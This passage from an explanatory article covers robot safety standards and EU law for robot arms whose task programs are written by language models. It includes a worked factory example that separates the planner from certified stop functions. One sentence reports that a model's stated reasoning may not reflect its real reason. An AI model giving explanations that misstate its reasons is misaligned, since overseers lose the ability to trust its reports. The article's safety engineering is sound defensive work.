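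The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing a button, whereas a protective stop has to work every time a person walks in. A designer can depart from these defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment with more documentation.

The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. These robots usually need only level b. The edition incorporates the earlier specification for robots that work beside people, including limits on contact force and pressure. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that Part 2 has grown from 72 to 223 pages.

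The American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218, according to its publisher, the automation trade association A3. It adds a third part, which ANSI describes as guidance for users of robot cells and which has no ISO 10218 equivalent. That guidance may matter more when a robot uses a language model, because the user can change what the robot does just by talking to it.

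In Europe, both parts of the 2025 edition became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are listed under the old Machinery Directive, which the EU repeals on 20 January 2027. Draft minutes of the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) show that in April the Commission was prioritising its first list of standards for the new Regulation.

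### When a language model rewrites the program

According to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, the 2025 standards define a complete robot application as a machine made up of the robot system, workpieces, supporting equipment and task program. A language model that writes a new task program therefore changes part of the machine that the integrator (the company that built the cell) has assessed.

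A practical reading of the rules is that the integrator assesses a range of programs in advance, because a robot that takes spoken orders would be useless if each new program needed a full risk assessment. The integrator fixes the tools, the heaviest load, the permitted materials, the highest speed and the space in which the arm may move, then assesses the worst combination. Any program within those limits is already covered. For example, a program that stacks boxes in a different order needs no new assessment. If the integrator assumed rounded plastic boxes, however, a program that picks up sheet metal needs one, because a sharp edge concentrates the force of a collision on a small area of skin.

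The European Union's Machinery Regulation supports this reading, although it does not refer to language models. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that meets three conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- it calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough

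Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. Suppose a model that normally directs a robot to move castings writes a program for grinding them. If a new guard, wired into the safety controller, is needed against the sparks, the change is substantial. The model is not a legal person, so the responsibility would presumably fall on the factory that let the model run the program.

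A change can also need review without meeting all three conditions. If a new program makes the arm swing a heavy part past a walkway, and a fixed fence is enough to protect people, the modification is probably not substantial in law, but somebody still has to notice that the fence is needed. Software should therefore compare each new program with the assessed limits and block any program that exceeds them until a qualified person has reviewed it.

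The Regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and it forbids the machine or its operators to change settings or rules where this could create a hazardous situation. So a language model may rewrite the task, but it must not be able to change the boundary at which the arm stops for a person.

### The European Machinery Regulation

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and intended for temporary use in laboratories, so it would not cover many of the experimental robot arms in published trials, but it would cover a commercial laboratory robot.

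Who assesses a product depends on whether it appears in Annex I of the Regulation, a list of higher-risk categories.

| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Part A | A notified body, always |
| Machine with such a system built in | Part A | A notified body, for the built-in system only |
| Conventional device that detects people, or a logic unit for safety functions | Part B | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
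| Robot cell with none of these | Not listed | The manufacturer |

The limit in the second row is the agreed interpretation in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Under this limit, a manufacturer does not need to have a whole production line examined because one camera system on it uses machine learning.

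A language-model planner that performs no safety function belongs in neither category of Part A, so adding one does not by itself bring in a notified body. A learned vision system that decides when to stop the arm may well bring one in, depending on what "self-evolving behaviour" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term and argues that it covers more than many technologists assume. The same vision system could be in Part B if the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or in Part A if it also includes a neural network that learned to recognise people in training and has not changed since.

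The Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle this, although it will not be legally binding. The Commission released provisional versions of four chapters in November 2026, including one on control systems and protection against tampering. However, the guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Industry groups had already complained that companies and authorities might interpret such provisions differently. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) asked the EU for more time. A manufacturer that wants to sell a learned safety component in January would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

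The European Union's Regulation adds further duties for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also respond appropriately to people's words and gestures, and tell operators what it is about to do and why. The tests of written reasoning showed that a model's stated reason may not be the real one, so the announced movement is more dependable than the explanation.

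### How machinery left most of the AI Act

Until July 2026, a robot with an AI safety component was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most of those duties do not apply directly. The Commission has proposed the same move for medical devices.

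The Commission must amend the Machinery Regulation to include requirements corresponding to these duties, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, but that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

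The Omnibus also narrows which AI counts as a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or assisting users do not perform a safety function, which seems to exclude a language model that only plans a robot's work.

The exemption may not be complete, because the second branch of the amended definition covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. If a wrong plan could injure someone, a planner might qualify even though nobody intended it as a protection. The usual separation between planner and safety functions therefore helps legally as well as technically. If the independent safety functions make every plan tolerable, a manufacturer can much more easily argue that the planner does not qualify, since a bad plan then endangers nobody unless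 those functions fail too.

### Whether learned components belong in safety functions

Some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report is more flexible and classifies each use of AI in two ways, first by how close the AI is to the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

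The second way the report classifies AI technology is by how well engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. Existing standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in 2024. The report expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into Classes II and III, and a large language model looks like a clear case of Class III.

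The report offers a workable approach for a Class III model only at level D. At that level, existing standards apply to the safety function as usual, and the model may even keep learning while the machine is in use.

Putting the model on a separate computer is not enough to reach level D. The report's examples of indirect effects include AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. A language model could do this by repeatedly sending the arm towards places where people stand. A relay good for a million operations would last about 19 years with one protective stop every ten minutes, but less than two years with one every minute. Engineers should either base their calculations on the highest rate of stops the planner could cause or have the safety controller lock the robot after too many stops.

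Engineers who would bar learned components from safety functions can argue that these components lack a specification and would take impossibly long to test. They can also argue that a ban would sacrifice little, because scanners, relays and brakes already stop robots reliably. According to the report, a model that keeps learning also moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

A learned camera system, however, might detect an outstretched hand that an ankle-height scanner misses. Banning the camera to preserve a reliability figure that covers only leg detection would leave the hand unprotected. The report discusses ways to contain the risk, such as a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits and redundant components of different designs.

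For person detection, the two positions can be reconciled by keeping the certified scanner responsible for the required performance level and allowing the camera only to slow or stop the arm earlier. The camera then needs no certified reliability, because the scanner still protects people if the camera fails. However, engineers can't use the camera to justify a weaker scanner, and needless stops might tempt workers to switch the camera off. The argument for admitting learned components does not extend to using language models as the only protection, because they are slow and nobody has shown that their failure rates are anywhere near those in the table of performance levels.

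The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, a successor to the report, is in preparation. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements". BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as including both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. The second case is the relevant one for language-model planners. Part 3 will give examples of application, and voting on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

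### A factory arm that takes spoken orders

Suppose a robot arm moves 8 kg castings from a conveyor to one of two benches. A worker says "put the next one on the left bench", and a language model turns the instruction into a plan. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, which has no fence.

| Part | Job | Certified reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and speech recogniser | Turn the order into text | None |
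| Language model | Chooses the casting and the bench | None |
| Gate on the plan | Refuses positions and parts that are not on a list | None, if no safety function relies on it |
| Motion controller | Moves the joints | None |
| Scanner, safety controller and power cut-off | Stop the arm before a person can reach it | Level d |
| Speed monitoring | Enforces reduced speed when a task requires it | Level d |
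| Emergency stop button | Stops everything | Level c |
| Gripper | Keeps hold of the casting if the power fails | Depends on the risk assessment |

If the worker says "don't start yet" and the recogniser drops the first word, the model sends the arm a start command. But the scanner detects the worker inside the protected area and the safety controller keeps the arm still, so the mistake doesn't affect the worker's safety, however often it happens.

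The worker could also say "stop", and the robot should obey, but a spoken order can't replace the button. Restarting needs more caution than stopping. The European Union's Regulation generally requires a deliberate action on a control device to restart a machine, with an exception for automatic operation that creates no hazardous situation. A physical reset button outside the protected area meets this requirement more convincingly than the words "carry on", because a microphone might pick those up from a radio. For controls that can trigger several actions, the Regulation also requires the machine to display the chosen action clearly and, where necessary, prompt for confirmation. If a microphone counts as such a control, showing "casting to left bench" on a screen before the arm moves would be a sensible way to comply.

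When a safety function needs every part to work, the parts' dangerous failure rates add up. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 0.2 times per million hours, the safety controller 0.1 times and the power cut-off 0.3 times. The total is 0.6, which meets level d. Now suppose passing trolleys keep stopping the arm, so an engineer lets the language model check a camera image and cancel the stop if it sees no person. If people enter six times an hour and the model misses one in 10,000 of them, it wrongly cancels 600 stops per million hours. This makes dangerous failures about a thousand times more frequent. The engineer should reroute the trolleys instead.

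A part can also take on a safety function without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose some castings arrive at 300°C, and only the gate's list keeps the model from putting them on a bench where people work with bare hands. The scanner and the speed limit don't protect against burns, so the gate now performs a safety function, and the integrator has to give it a required level. A certified temperature sensor that blocks the gripper could perform that function instead. Letting every casting cool before it reaches the conveyor would be better still, because then an error in the gate couldn't burn anyone.
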